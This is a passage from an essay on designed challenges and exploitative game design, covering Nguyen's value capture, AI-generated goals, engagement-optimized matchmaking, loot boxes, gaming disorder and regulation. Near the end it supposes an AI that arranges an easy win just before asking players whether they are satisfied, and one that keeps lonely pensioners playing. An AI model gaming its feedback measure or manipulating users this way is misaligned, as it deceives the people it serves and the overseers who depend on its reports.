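The arithmetic also cannot establish that 75 percent is the right success rate. Jansen and colleagues (2013) had 207 children either practice arithmetic for six weeks with a program of this type or carry on as usual. The program aimed for a different success rate in each group that used it. Children with higher success rates improved more, almost entirely because they attempted more problems. But the children's sense of competence at mathematics rose equally in all groups, including the one that had not used the program. This study is closer to a proper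 test of moderate difficulty than most research on games, and its results favored fairly easy problems. Children doing sums may want something different from adults who have chosen a hard hobby.

Players also tend to want to choose their own level of challenge. In *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (2016), Smeddinck and colleagues compared games that adjusted their difficulty automatically with games that let players choose it. The method affected how much autonomy players felt, and most preferred to choose, but the rest of their experience was much the same. An hour with a simple game may be too short for losing that choice to matter, but someone who let software pick her challenges for years would give up much more.

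Whether players mind knowing about the adjustment seems to depend on what it is for. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told some players that a game would adapt to them, though it did not. These players felt more immersed than those who had not been told this. Gerling and colleagues (2014), however, studied pairs playing a dance game and found that when the game openly helped the weaker dancer, the players' self-esteem fell and they felt less close to each other. Hidden help raised their self-esteem.

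Someone playing alone may welcome a game that adapts to them, but a player who sees that she is being helped in a contest learns that she could not have managed without it. Hiding the help avoids this but deceives her. If she later finds out that the software arranged half her victories, she may doubt the other half too, and on Hurka's account she achieved less than she thought. Golfers and Go players have long used handicaps without much embarrassment, perhaps because the rule is public and they agree to it before they start.

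### Tasks, coaching and help from AI

Dynamic difficulty adjustment usually selects from tasks that people have made, but newer systems can also make the tasks. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng and colleagues trained an AI to compose chess positions and rewarded it for puzzles with a single, counterintuitive solution. Chess experts rated a selection of these as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles from books, and nearly as good as classic compositions. People had chosen the best ones for the experts to judge, so the average puzzle was presumably worse. But people who like chess problems would have no reason to turn these down just because a machine composed them.

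AI can also help people with goals they already have. In *Bloom* (2025), Jörke and colleagues gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, half of them with an AI coach to talk to. Both groups became more active, and the coach made no clear difference to how much they exercised. But people with the coach enjoyed exercise more, were more confident that it was good for them, and were kinder to themselves about lapses. The study was small and short, but these are the kinds of benefits one would expect from an autonomy-supportive coach.

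The results are less encouraging when AI does part of the task. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with 3,562 people. Some participants used an AI for a first task, such as writing or brainstorming, and then did a different task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task but not on the second. Once working alone, they felt more in control but also more bored and less motivated than before. The tasks were brief and the participants had signed up for an online study, so these effects may not last. Still, the results suggest that an AI that is good at setting challenges could be a poor collaborator on them. Relying on AI for some tasks might also make challenges people later do alone, such as crosswords, less enjoyable.

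These studies give little reason to think that a goal is worse just because an AI set it. But nearly all of them cover single tasks or a few weeks. None shows what happens to people's values after years of living by someone else's goals, which is the part of the problem Nguyen has worked on.

### How a score can take over

In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a relative's long European vacation with John and Shelley, who wore step counters. The relative had looked forward to operas and dinners with them, but they turned down the opera because it did not involve enough steps, and they canceled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because only steps had a number attached.

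His name for what happened to them is value capture, and it has three parts:

1. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out.
2. She enters a setting, often an institution, that offers her a simplified version of those values, usually as a number.
3. The simplified version comes to dominate her decisions, and she does not adapt it to herself.

The third part separates capture from ordinary use. Someone who counts her steps for three months and then asks whether she feels any healthier is still in charge. Capture can also be hard to notice in oneself. A scholar may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every article she writes by its citation count.

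Nguyen loves scores in games, so he has to explain why they do harm elsewhere. In *The Score* (2026), he describes The Mind, a card game in which players must play numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. Nobody needs the cards in order, but because the players all want this for half an hour, they develop a shared sense of timing that can feel like telepathy. As in all striving play, the players take up the goal for the sake of the struggle and forget about it when they put the cards away. They also get a rest from ordinary life, where it is hard to say whether letting a happy child stay up two hours late is good parenting.

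A game's score also can't mismeasure winning the way a step count can mismeasure health, because the game's rules define winning. A step count leaves out the calm of paddling across a lake and the company of a team, and it goes up even if walking is ruining someone's knees.

Nguyen argues that better measures would not remove the problem, because large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to people who don't know the circumstances. His best example is the hide, an old English unit for the amount of land needed to support a family, which was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. The hide measured what families cared about, but only local people could tell how big one was. Because an acre is the same size everywhere, a distant official can use it, but it does not show whether a family could live on the land.

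American law schools used to have different missions, and applicants had to think about which suited them. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants came to want the highest-ranked school that would take them, according to sociologists whose work Nguyen draws on. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) repeats Nguyen's point that some schools spent money on attracting unlikely applicants so that they could reject more people. The schools were responding to incentives, since a fall in the rankings cost them donations. The applicants are the clearer case of capture, because many seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake.

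The contrast between games and institutions is less sharp than this suggests, because Nguyen himself was captured by the score in a game, climbing. Climbs have difficulty grades, and for a few years the grades did him good, because trying for the next one made him pay attention to how he moved. Then he stopped improving and became miserable. He recovered by choosing moderately hard climbs and repeating them until he could do them gracefully. Unlike the score in The Mind, a climbing grade stays with the climber from one weekend to the next, as a chess rating does. The risk seems to come from scores that outlast the game, which matters for anyone designing challenges to fill a lifetime.

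### Whether consent is enough

The best objection to Nguyen is that people often choose to be captured. Someone who buys a step counter knows that the number will bother her, and buys it for that reason. She wants to walk more, has failed to do it by willpower, and now succeeds. Her autonomy seems to have increased, because she is finally doing what she had decided to do.

An earlier version of Nguyen's paper held that value capture violates autonomy. He dropped that claim, partly because everyone gets values from parents, friends and culture, though he is undecided about whether a better version of the argument could work. He now argues that captured values fit people badly, whether or not they agreed to them. People find out what suits them by living with a goal and noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, and they flourish if they can adjust the goal accordingly. Someone who adopts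 a measure exactly as given cannot do this. Nguyen compares their consent to clicking "agree" on a software license, which users can accept or refuse but not change.

Nguyen thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for vaccination or carbon emissions, where millions of people have to act together. He sees much less to gain from them in fitness or music. Henderson explains in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul* that Nguyen calls this selective approach "value federalism", by analogy with leaving some laws to the nation and others to the town.

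This is a good answer for someone who has followed the same number for ten years. It is weaker for a beginner, who has no subtle values about exercise for the number to displace and may never acquire any unless something gets her to start. Nguyen more or less grants this in Mounk's interview *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, where he says that chasing a number can be very good for some people for a while, provided they later ask whether it is still the right target. So his only concern about the woman who bought the step counter is whether she will ever ask. He offers little help to people who are already stuck in other people's games, and Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes him admitting that escaping them is "incredibly hard".

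AI strengthens the case for designed challenges. Nguyen objects mainly to standardization, and institutions standardize because they have to compare millions of people. An AI that set challenges for one climber would not have to compare her with anybody. It could notice that she came home happy from graceful climbs and miserable from hard ones, and stop mentioning difficulty grades. Her goals would then fit her very well, perhaps better than any she would have found herself.

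If so, Nguyen's argument gives her no reason to object, because he values adjusting one's own goals only for the better fit that results. Anyone who still feels that she has lost something must rely on an argument from autonomy that he left open, that taking part in forming one's own values is good in itself. Philosophers disagree about this. White (2024) argues in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* against the popular view that the harm of AI's influence lies in a loss of control. The experiments on motivation can't settle the question either, since they measure whether people feel that a goal is theirs, and the woman might feel this completely.

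A more practical worry is that people might be unable to step back from designed challenges. According to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), Nguyen thinks games are safe largely because people can leave them and ask whether they were worth the effort. Today, a climber who is sick of grades can go home to her job and her children and see that the grades do not matter much. If nearly everything she did were a designed challenge, she would mostly be leaving one score for another. She would need some part of her life that nobody had designed, if only to judge the games from outside them.

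Some people would want a large part of their lives to be like that. Henderson mentions a reader named Adam, who dislikes games but loves hiking, and suggests that Adam may be unusually sensitive to others telling him what to want. An AI could design Adam a superb hike with a summit to reach by noon, and he might enjoy it less than wandering.

A personal AI would also fit the goals it set to a person only as well as it could measure what was good for her. In *The Score*, Nguyen describes meeting some computer scientists, a few years before ChatGPT, who were building an AI to make art. When he asked what counted as success, he learned that one team was using Netflix's data on how many hours people had watched. He objected that the AI would learn to make addictive shows instead of good ones. They replied that this was the dataset they had, and that they would use a better one for good art if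 he could show them one.

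## When the design of challenges exploits the player

The computer scientists in Nguyen's story used hours watched because they had no better number. Game companies have much the same problem. Their servers record how long people play, how soon they come back and what they buy, but not whether playing did them any good. Engagement optimization means tuning a product to raise those recorded numbers.

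Exploitative design can be hard to distinguish from good design because both use the same techniques. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide to running experiments on players, suggests adjusting difficulty so that people feel more competent at puzzles, and improving matching so that teammates feel closer. For players who spend little time in the game's shop, it advises designers to "create monetization need and desire". The same designer could follow all of this advice, so it is hard to tell from her techniques whom she is serving, and more useful to ask which metric she is trying to raise.

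### What playing time measures

If people played more whenever a game met their needs better, a company that maximized playing time would benefit its players without meaning to. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, tested whether people do play more in that case. For 30 days, 555 American adults answered a short daily survey while Xbox, Steam and Nintendo logged their play. When players rated their latest session one point higher than usual for meeting their needs, on a seven-point scale, they rated their life as a whole 0.24 points higher for meeting their needs. But how well the session met their needs hardly predicted whether they would play again. People played within 24 hours of about 52 percent of the surveys. An extra point of satisfaction would raise that to roughly 53 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

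Ballou and colleagues found much the same in 102,000 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a jet of water. About 9,000 players rated their competence and autonomy as they played. If a player's ratings rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, her session would last only about six minutes longer and she would return about four hours sooner. Players' actual ratings varied far less between sessions.

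Habit may explain this. A man who starts a game every night once his children are asleep will probably do so whether or not last night's session was good. A very satisfying session might also leave people feeling they have had enough for now.

Playing time is a poor measure of how much a game benefits its players. Suppose a company tests two versions of a puzzle game and judges them by playing time. One makes people feel clever, while the other is duller but sends a reminder every evening. If the reminder adds ten minutes of play and feeling clever adds one, the company will keep the duller version and believe it has improved the game.

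But none of this proves that maximizing playing time does harm. Playing time is only weakly linked to satisfaction, which doesn't mean that satisfaction falls as play rises. In the panel studies described earlier, an extra hour of play made almost no difference to well-being in either direction. The results also come from ordinary variation in people's days, and if a company deliberately pushed playing time up, the effect on players could be better or worse than those results suggest. The results don't cover longer periods either. People may abandon an unsatisfying game after six months even if their dissatisfaction never changes what they do on a given day, so whether players are still around a year later might be a better measure of satisfaction than minutes per day.

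### A matchmaking algorithm that minimizes quitting

In online games, a matchmaking system decides who plays whom, and most systems try to pair people of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing them so that as few as possible stop playing. Several of the researchers worked for Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For every possible pair of waiting players, use their skill ratings to predict the chance of each result.
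2. Predict how likely each player is to quit after a win, a loss or a draw, based on her last ten matches and how much she has played lately. In the study, quitting meant not starting another match within eight hours.
3. Weight those quitting probabilities by the chance of each result, and add up the two players' risks to get the expected number of quitters from that pair.
4. Out of all the ways to pair everybody, choose the one with the lowest total.

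None of these steps refers to fairness. An example with four imaginary players and invented figures shows what can result. There are no draws in the example.

| Player | Skill | Quits after a win | Quits after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has just lost three times | High | 10% | 50% |
| Ben | High | 10% | 20% |
| Cleo | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Dan, who keeps playing whatever happens | Low | 10% | 10% |

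Suppose that equals win half the time, that a player one level higher wins 80 percent of the time, and that a player two levels higher wins 90 percent. If Ana plays Ben, her risk of quitting is half of 10 percent plus half of 50 percent, or 30 percent. If she plays Dan, it is nine tenths of 10 percent plus one tenth of 50 percent, or 14 percent. The same calculation for everyone gives these totals:

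| Pairing | Stronger player's chance of winning | Expected quitters out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cleo–Dan | 50% and 80% | 0.69 |
| Ana–Cleo and Ben–Dan | 80% and 90% | 0.65 |
| Ana–Dan and Ben–Cleo | 90% and 80% | 0.62 |

The top pairing is the fairest, but the bottom one keeps the most players. Over a thousand such groups, it would prevent about 70 people from quitting. It does this by giving Ana an easy win against Dan, who will lose nine times out of ten. This works because Dan comes back even when he loses. The algorithm would choose the same pairing whether he loves learning from better players or is unable to stop.

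In real matches from an EA game, Chen and colleagues found that 5.1 percent of players stopped for at least a week after three straight losses, compared with 3.7 percent after three straight wins and about 2.6 percent after some mixed results. They then simulated their matchmaking algorithm 10,000 times on pools of various sizes. In a pool of 500 players, it kept an average of 261.2 per round, while matching by skill kept 259.2. An algorithm designed to lose as many players as possible still kept 258.2, so the choice of opponents made little difference. In the smallest pool, of 100 players, matching by skill did slightly better than their algorithm.

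The average gain over skill matching was 0.7 percent per round. Chen and colleagues calculate that this would compound to 15 percent over 20 rounds, but they did not simulate 20 rounds with the same people. The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairings and to determine who quit, so it assumed the model's predictions were right.

They also argue that fair matching can be the worst policy. If quitting depended only on the latest result, and the quit rate after a draw were higher than the average of the rates after a win and after a loss, then a system that produced many draws would lose the most players. The mathematics is correct, but in their data about a fifth of matches were draws regardless of how evenly matched the players were, so fair matching would not have produced more draws.

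Chen and colleagues mention that a company could choose a target other than quitting, such as playing time or spending. The pairing step would stay the same.

### What companies are known to have used

A published method is not evidence that any company uses it on its customers. Chen and colleagues report a simulation, not a live system. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* proposes a related method that plans many matches ahead. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), that method raised engagement by 4 to 6 percent over skill matching in an analysis of 5.4 million chess games on Lichess, but this was also a model, not a trial on players. In 2017, the publisher Activision received a patent for matching players to encourage them to buy things, for example by pairing a novice with an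 expert who owns a desirable weapon. The company said it had not used the method in any game.

The evidence of deployment is better for other systems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *EnMatch* that they put engagement-based matchmaking into two live games. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a system that EA used in several games to keep players progressing for as long as possible. The system raised engagement by up to 9 percent and had no clear effect on revenue.

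Players sometimes suspect more manipulation than anyone has shown. A 2020 lawsuit accused EA of secretly weakening people's footballers in *FIFA* to push people into buying packs of new ones. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit after seeing technical information and speaking to EA's engineers, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. EA acknowledges in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it holds a patent for adjusting difficulty, but denies that the technology was ever in *FIFA*.

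Fairer matches can also keep players coming back. In early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching for half the North American players of a *Call of Duty* game. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports that fewer players returned within two weeks in every group except the most skilled tenth, who came back more often because they had weaker opponents to beat. *CUPID* (2024) describes another live test, in which a system that made team battles fairer also led people to play more of them. Ana's easy win therefore shows only what can happen.

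Activision admits that it can't measure fun directly, so it relies on signs such as continued play, quitting mid-match and player surveys. Its analysts say that quitting is strongly associated with less reported fun, which makes it a better sign than hours played. They also ran the test without telling players, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

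### An easier game that earned more

Many phone games are free to play and make their money from advertising and small purchases. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analyzed an experiment that a company ran on about 330,000 players of a puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush*. All of them had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. The company gave a randomly chosen 42 percent or so easier boards, with more pieces of the same color side by side. The less someone had played, the easier the boards became.

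On the first day, these players won 51 percent of their rounds, compared with 37 percent for the others. About 32 percent of these players came back the next day, compared with just under 30 percent of the others. Over a month, they averaged one more day of play and ten more rounds.

The company had expected an easier game to earn less, since many players spend money to get past hard levels. Players with easier boards were less likely to use paid help in any given round, but they played more rounds and became more willing to pay at what the company calls gates. From level 40 on, a gate after every twentieth level makes players wait five days or pay about a dollar. Ascarza and colleagues think that people who have just made good progress are more eager to continue. They estimate the extra revenue at seven or eight cents per player over 30 days, about four fifths of it from purchases. They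 used average advertising prices because the company did not share its real figures.

The easier boards themselves are hard to object to. A woman who had been stuck on level 57 for a week probably enjoyed getting past it, though nobody asked her whether she did. The gates are harder to defend, because a five-day wait doesn't improve the puzzle and exists so that the company can sell a way around it. By making the boards easier, the company made people more willing to pay to get past the gates. Among players who had been stuck on a level for many rounds, easier boards increased play by more than average, but they increased spending by more than average only at the gates. The largest increase in spending, more than twice the average, came from people who had already paid for something before level 20.

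### Loot boxes and who pays for them

Only about 4 percent of the players in that game spent money. When so few people pay, a test that compares revenue mostly measures what gets those few to spend. A man who spends $400 a month counts as much as a hundred people who spend $4 each, so a change that made him spend $100 more would look like a success even if 20 of the others left.

Exploitative design matters most in loot boxes, which are virtual containers with random contents. A player pays, say, two dollars for a small chance of a rare costume or a better footballer, and usually gets something she did not want. In *Secondary Analysis of Loot Box Data* (2021), James Close and colleagues combined earlier surveys and found that the top 5 percent of loot box buyers accounted for about half of the spending. Around a third of these heavy buyers met the usual threshold for problem gambling. Spending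 rose with gambling problems but not with income, so the heaviest spenders are not simply the richest players. However, volunteers reported these figures themselves, and companies have rarely let researchers check them.

A meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of about 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. The correlation is modest but appears in study after study. It has at least three possible explanations: loot boxes may lead people into gambling, people who already gamble too much may find loot boxes attractive, or impulsive people may do more of both.

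Two studies go a little further than correlation. Brooks and Clark followed young adults for six months in *The Gamblers of the Future?* (2023). Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling. This is consistent with loot boxes leading people to gamble, though impulsive people might have taken up both anyway, in that order. David Zendle (2019) surveyed 112 players of *Heroes of the Storm* before and after its developer removed loot boxes. Problem gamblers then spent less, while other players' spending changed little. The sample is small, but the result suggests that problem gamblers had spent money because of the loot boxes, and not just because they spend heavily on whatever a game sells.

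The direction of causation matters less than the debate implies for judging whether loot boxes exploit people. If loot boxes create gambling problems, they do serious harm, but even if they only attract people who already have such problems, the seller still earns a large share of its income from customers who struggle to stop.

### Gaming disorder

The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, which took effect in 2022, includes gaming disorder. A person with the disorder has lost control over her gaming, puts it before other interests and continues despite the harm it does, normally for at least a year. The gaming must also seriously damage her family life, education, work or another important part of her life, so playing for long hours is not enough for a diagnosis. In a review of prevalence studies, Stevens and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 3 percent of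 people have the disorder, or about 2 percent when counting only studies with better samples.

Espen Aarseth and colleagues opposed the diagnosis in their *Scholars' Open Debate Paper* (2017), arguing that the evidence was weak, that the criteria borrowed too much from drug addiction and gambling, and that heavy play is often a way of coping with another problem. Clinicians who supported the diagnosis replied that patients were already asking for help and needed a recognized condition to get it. Both sides may be right, since people can need treatment for a problem whose causes nobody has established.

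Studies that follow children over time have not settled whether problem gaming causes other difficulties or results from them. Douglas Gentile and colleagues (2011) followed 3,034 young people in Singapore for two years. Those who were impulsive or had poor social skills were more likely to develop problems with gaming, and depression and anxiety tended to come afterwards. This suggests that gaming causes some of the harm. But the British research on need frustration described earlier points to trouble in the rest of a player's life, and almost no one has randomly assigned children to years of heavy gaming.

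In the daily surveys by Ballou and colleagues, players were no more likely to play over the next day when they felt more frustrated in life than usual. This is evidence against the view that unhappy people play to compensate. Compensation might still build up over months, or occur mainly in people with a disorder, who may have been rare in this sample.

None of this research can show by itself that a design is exploitative, because a diagnosis describes the player rather than the game, and some people lose control over games that don't try to sell them anything. Knowing which features make stopping harder would be more useful to designers, but there is much less evidence about that.

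### Five tests for exploitation

A designer exploits a player by gaining from something that works against the player's interests. This definition is hard to apply, and people have proposed several signs of exploitation.

One sign of exploitation is that a company hides its methods. A practice is suspect if the company would have to stop it once players understood it. Secrecy alone proves little, though, because mystery writers also hide what they are doing, and hidden help in a dance game made the weaker dancer feel better. The test is whether players would object if they found out. Most people would forgive a game for secretly giving them a few easy boards, but many would be angry to learn that it had chosen them to lose so that someone else would keep playing.

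Another test is whether players regret the challenge when they reflect on it. An advantage of this test is that players judge for themselves, but their answer depends on when they are asked. A marathon runner may regret the race at the thirtieth kilometer and be delighted the next day, while a gambler may feel wonderful at midnight and regret the night by morning. Someone who has fallen into value capture may have no regrets at all, because she now judges her life by the score.

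A designer can also exploit players by using their known weaknesses. All games depend on human psychology, including curiosity and the wish to finish things, so using a weakness should count as exploitation only if players themselves would like to resist it. This test is easiest to apply when a company has data on individuals. For example, a shop that sends a customer a chocolate discount on the day she starts a diet is doing something worse than a shop that discounts chocolate for everyone.

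The remaining two tests concern the designer's position and require no insight from the player. The first is whether the company earns more when players' needs are frustrated, and the five-day gate clearly fails it. The second is how much someone loses by leaving for a month. Some obstacles to leaving are innocent, since a violinist who stops practicing gets rusty and a footballer who leaves lets down her team. A designer who adds obstacles that do nothing for the activity is harder to excuse.

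Three cases show how the tests differ. The first is the streak, which counts the consecutive days someone has used an app. If she misses a day, it resets to zero unless she pays to restore it. The second is the loot box, which costs real money and has published odds. The third is a hard game, *Celeste*, which the player pays for once. She climbs a mountain and may fall a thousand times on the way.

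| Sign of exploitation | Daily streak | Paid loot box | *Celeste* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden means | No, the rule is plain | Partly, since players may not know why they see an offer | No |
| Regret on reflection | Some, though others are glad of the habit | Likely among the heaviest spenders | Little, since people who hate it can stop |
| Use of known weaknesses | Yes, the dislike of losing what one has built up | Yes, the pull of random rewards | Only stubbornness |
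| Profit from need frustration | Yes, from selling repairs | Yes, if the game is tedious without the contents | No |
| Obstacles to leaving | They grow every day | Past spending and offers that expire | Almost none |

*Celeste* frustrates players far more than the other two, so frustration alone cannot be the problem. The player has already paid for the game, so its makers gain nothing when she fails. They also included a mode, at no extra charge, that lets her slow the game down or make her character invincible.

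The streak is the most difficult case. Someone learning Persian may want a reason to open the app on days when she doesn't feel like it, and the fear of losing a 90-day streak gives her one. But a streak can also damage her motivation once it is broken. In *On or Off Track* (2023), Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were less likely to continue an activity when a record of it showed their streak as broken rather than intact, even if they had done the same amount. If the learner misses a day for a funeral, she knows just as much Persian as before, yet she may feel that she has lost everything and give up.

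To test what the streak is for, the company could let her turn it off, or have it count total days so that she wouldn't lose her progress by missing one. If the company refuses because fewer people would open the app, it is keeping the streak for its own benefit. The same test works for other features, and the removal of loot boxes from *Heroes of the Storm* was roughly an example.

Profit from frustration seems the most reliable of the five signs, because an outsider can check it against a company's accounts without guessing what anyone was thinking. But it misses cases where nobody earns anything, and in those cases the obstacles to leaving are more informative.

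### Whether free choice is an answer

Defenders of the industry can reply that nobody has to play. Most people pay nothing for a game that gives them hours of amusement, and those who do pay are mostly adults who have seen the price. A night at the opera is also expensive and leaves people with nothing they can keep. Calling players exploited may be a way of looking down on their taste.

This reply is a good one for most players and most games. A woman who spends four dollars a year on a puzzle game does not need protection from it. But most of the money comes from a few players, and they may not have chosen freely just because the many who spend little did. About a third of the heaviest loot box buyers have a gambling problem. People also consent only to what they know about. Someone who agrees to play *Call of Duty* has hardly agreed to a particular experiment on who her opponents will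 be, although most people would probably consider that experiment harmless.

People also sometimes choose to restrict their own choices. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Using it was optional, but those who got it cut their time on a group of popular apps, mostly social media, by an average of 16 percent over about three months. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. Games may be different, and the estimate implies that people would still choose most of their social media use. Still, if people sometimes do things they would not have chosen in advance, the fact that they did something does not show that they wanted to do it.

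If habit drives much of everyday play, as the research on playing time suggests, then a player's surroundings matter as much as her will. Ballou and colleagues suggest that parents and clinicians might do better to add friction, for example by making a game slower to start, than to look for a game that meets more needs. A company that removes all friction, by starting the next match automatically and taking payment with one tap, changes what people do without forbidding anything.

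The reply would be even weaker if people relied on designed challenges for meaning, because they could refuse any one of them but would have little else to turn to.

### The law in December 2026

European Union consumer rules prohibit misleading and aggressive sales practices and forbid sellers from directly urging children to buy things, but no EU law bans loot boxes or streaks by name. In March 2025, national consumer authorities published principles on how these rules apply to virtual currencies in games. Under these principles, companies should, for example, show prices in real money and avoid making people buy more currency than they need. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, though many games fall outside its definition of a platform. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover addictive design, but it had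 not become law by December 2026.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This might well cover an AI that learned to keep lonely pensioners playing until they stopped eating, but probably not one that wasted an hour of their day.

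Individual EU countries can go further. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling. But it hardly enforced the decision, and in 2022 Leon Xiao found loot boxes in 82 of the country's 100 highest-earning iPhone games (*Breaking Ban*, 2023).

The United States has no federal law on loot boxes, so the Federal Trade Commission uses its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over confusing buttons in *Fortnite* that led players to buy things by accident. In January 2025, the company that distributes *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million, to disclose the odds of its loot boxes and to stop selling them to children under 16 without a parent's consent. These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, though they give other companies reason to avoid the same practices.

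China regulates playing time as well as spending. Since 2021, it has allowed companies to offer online games to people under 18 only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Other rules cap minors' spending and require companies to publish loot box odds. In December 2023, regulators proposed a ban on rewards for logging in every day, which would have outlawed many streaks for adults too. Chinese game companies' share prices fell sharply, and a month later the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

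It is unclear whether time limits work. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after an earlier Chinese limit, imposed in 2019, and found no evidence that heavy play had declined. But their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed an effect on children alone.

Judged by the five tests, these laws deal mainly with hidden means and children's weaknesses. China limits how long minors can play, but the laws do little about a product that openly takes up more of an adult's time than she would like. Most of them also apply only when something is being sold, though the AI Act covers free systems too.

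### If the AI has nothing to sell

If a public body or a charity ran an AI that supplied free challenges to everyone, with no shop or advertising, gates and paid loot boxes would have no purpose, and nobody would charge to repair a streak. That would remove the worst practices described here, including nearly everything that can be detected by testing whether a designer profits from frustration.

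Removing the profit motive would not remove the need to measure success. The people in charge would still have to decide whether this month's version was better than last month's, and they would have the same records of who came back and for how long. A minister could cite rising participation as proof that the program worked. Lichess is a free site run by a charity, with no advertising, yet researchers calculated how different pairings could keep its users playing longer. Even if nobody profited, the calculation would still favor Ana over Dan.

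Asking people whether they were happy with their challenges would be an improvement. But if the AI asked at the end of each session, it might learn to arrange an easy victory just beforehand. It would get more honest answers by asking a month later, preferably after a break, and by including people who had left.

A designer without a sales target can also choose to limit how much people play. When Josh Wardle released the word puzzle *Wordle* in 2021, it was free, carried no advertising and offered one puzzle a day. He told The New York Times that he wanted only about three minutes of anyone's time. The game still counted each player's streak, but the limit of one puzzle a day makes this fairly harmless, because players can keep a streak going with about three minutes of play a day.

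An AI that supplied most of someone's challenges could not stop at three minutes, but it could tell them what it was maximizing, let them turn off any count that carried over from one day to the next, and make it easy to take a month off. It could also ask Dan whether he minded losing to Ana nine times out of ten, information the matchmaking algorithm did not need.
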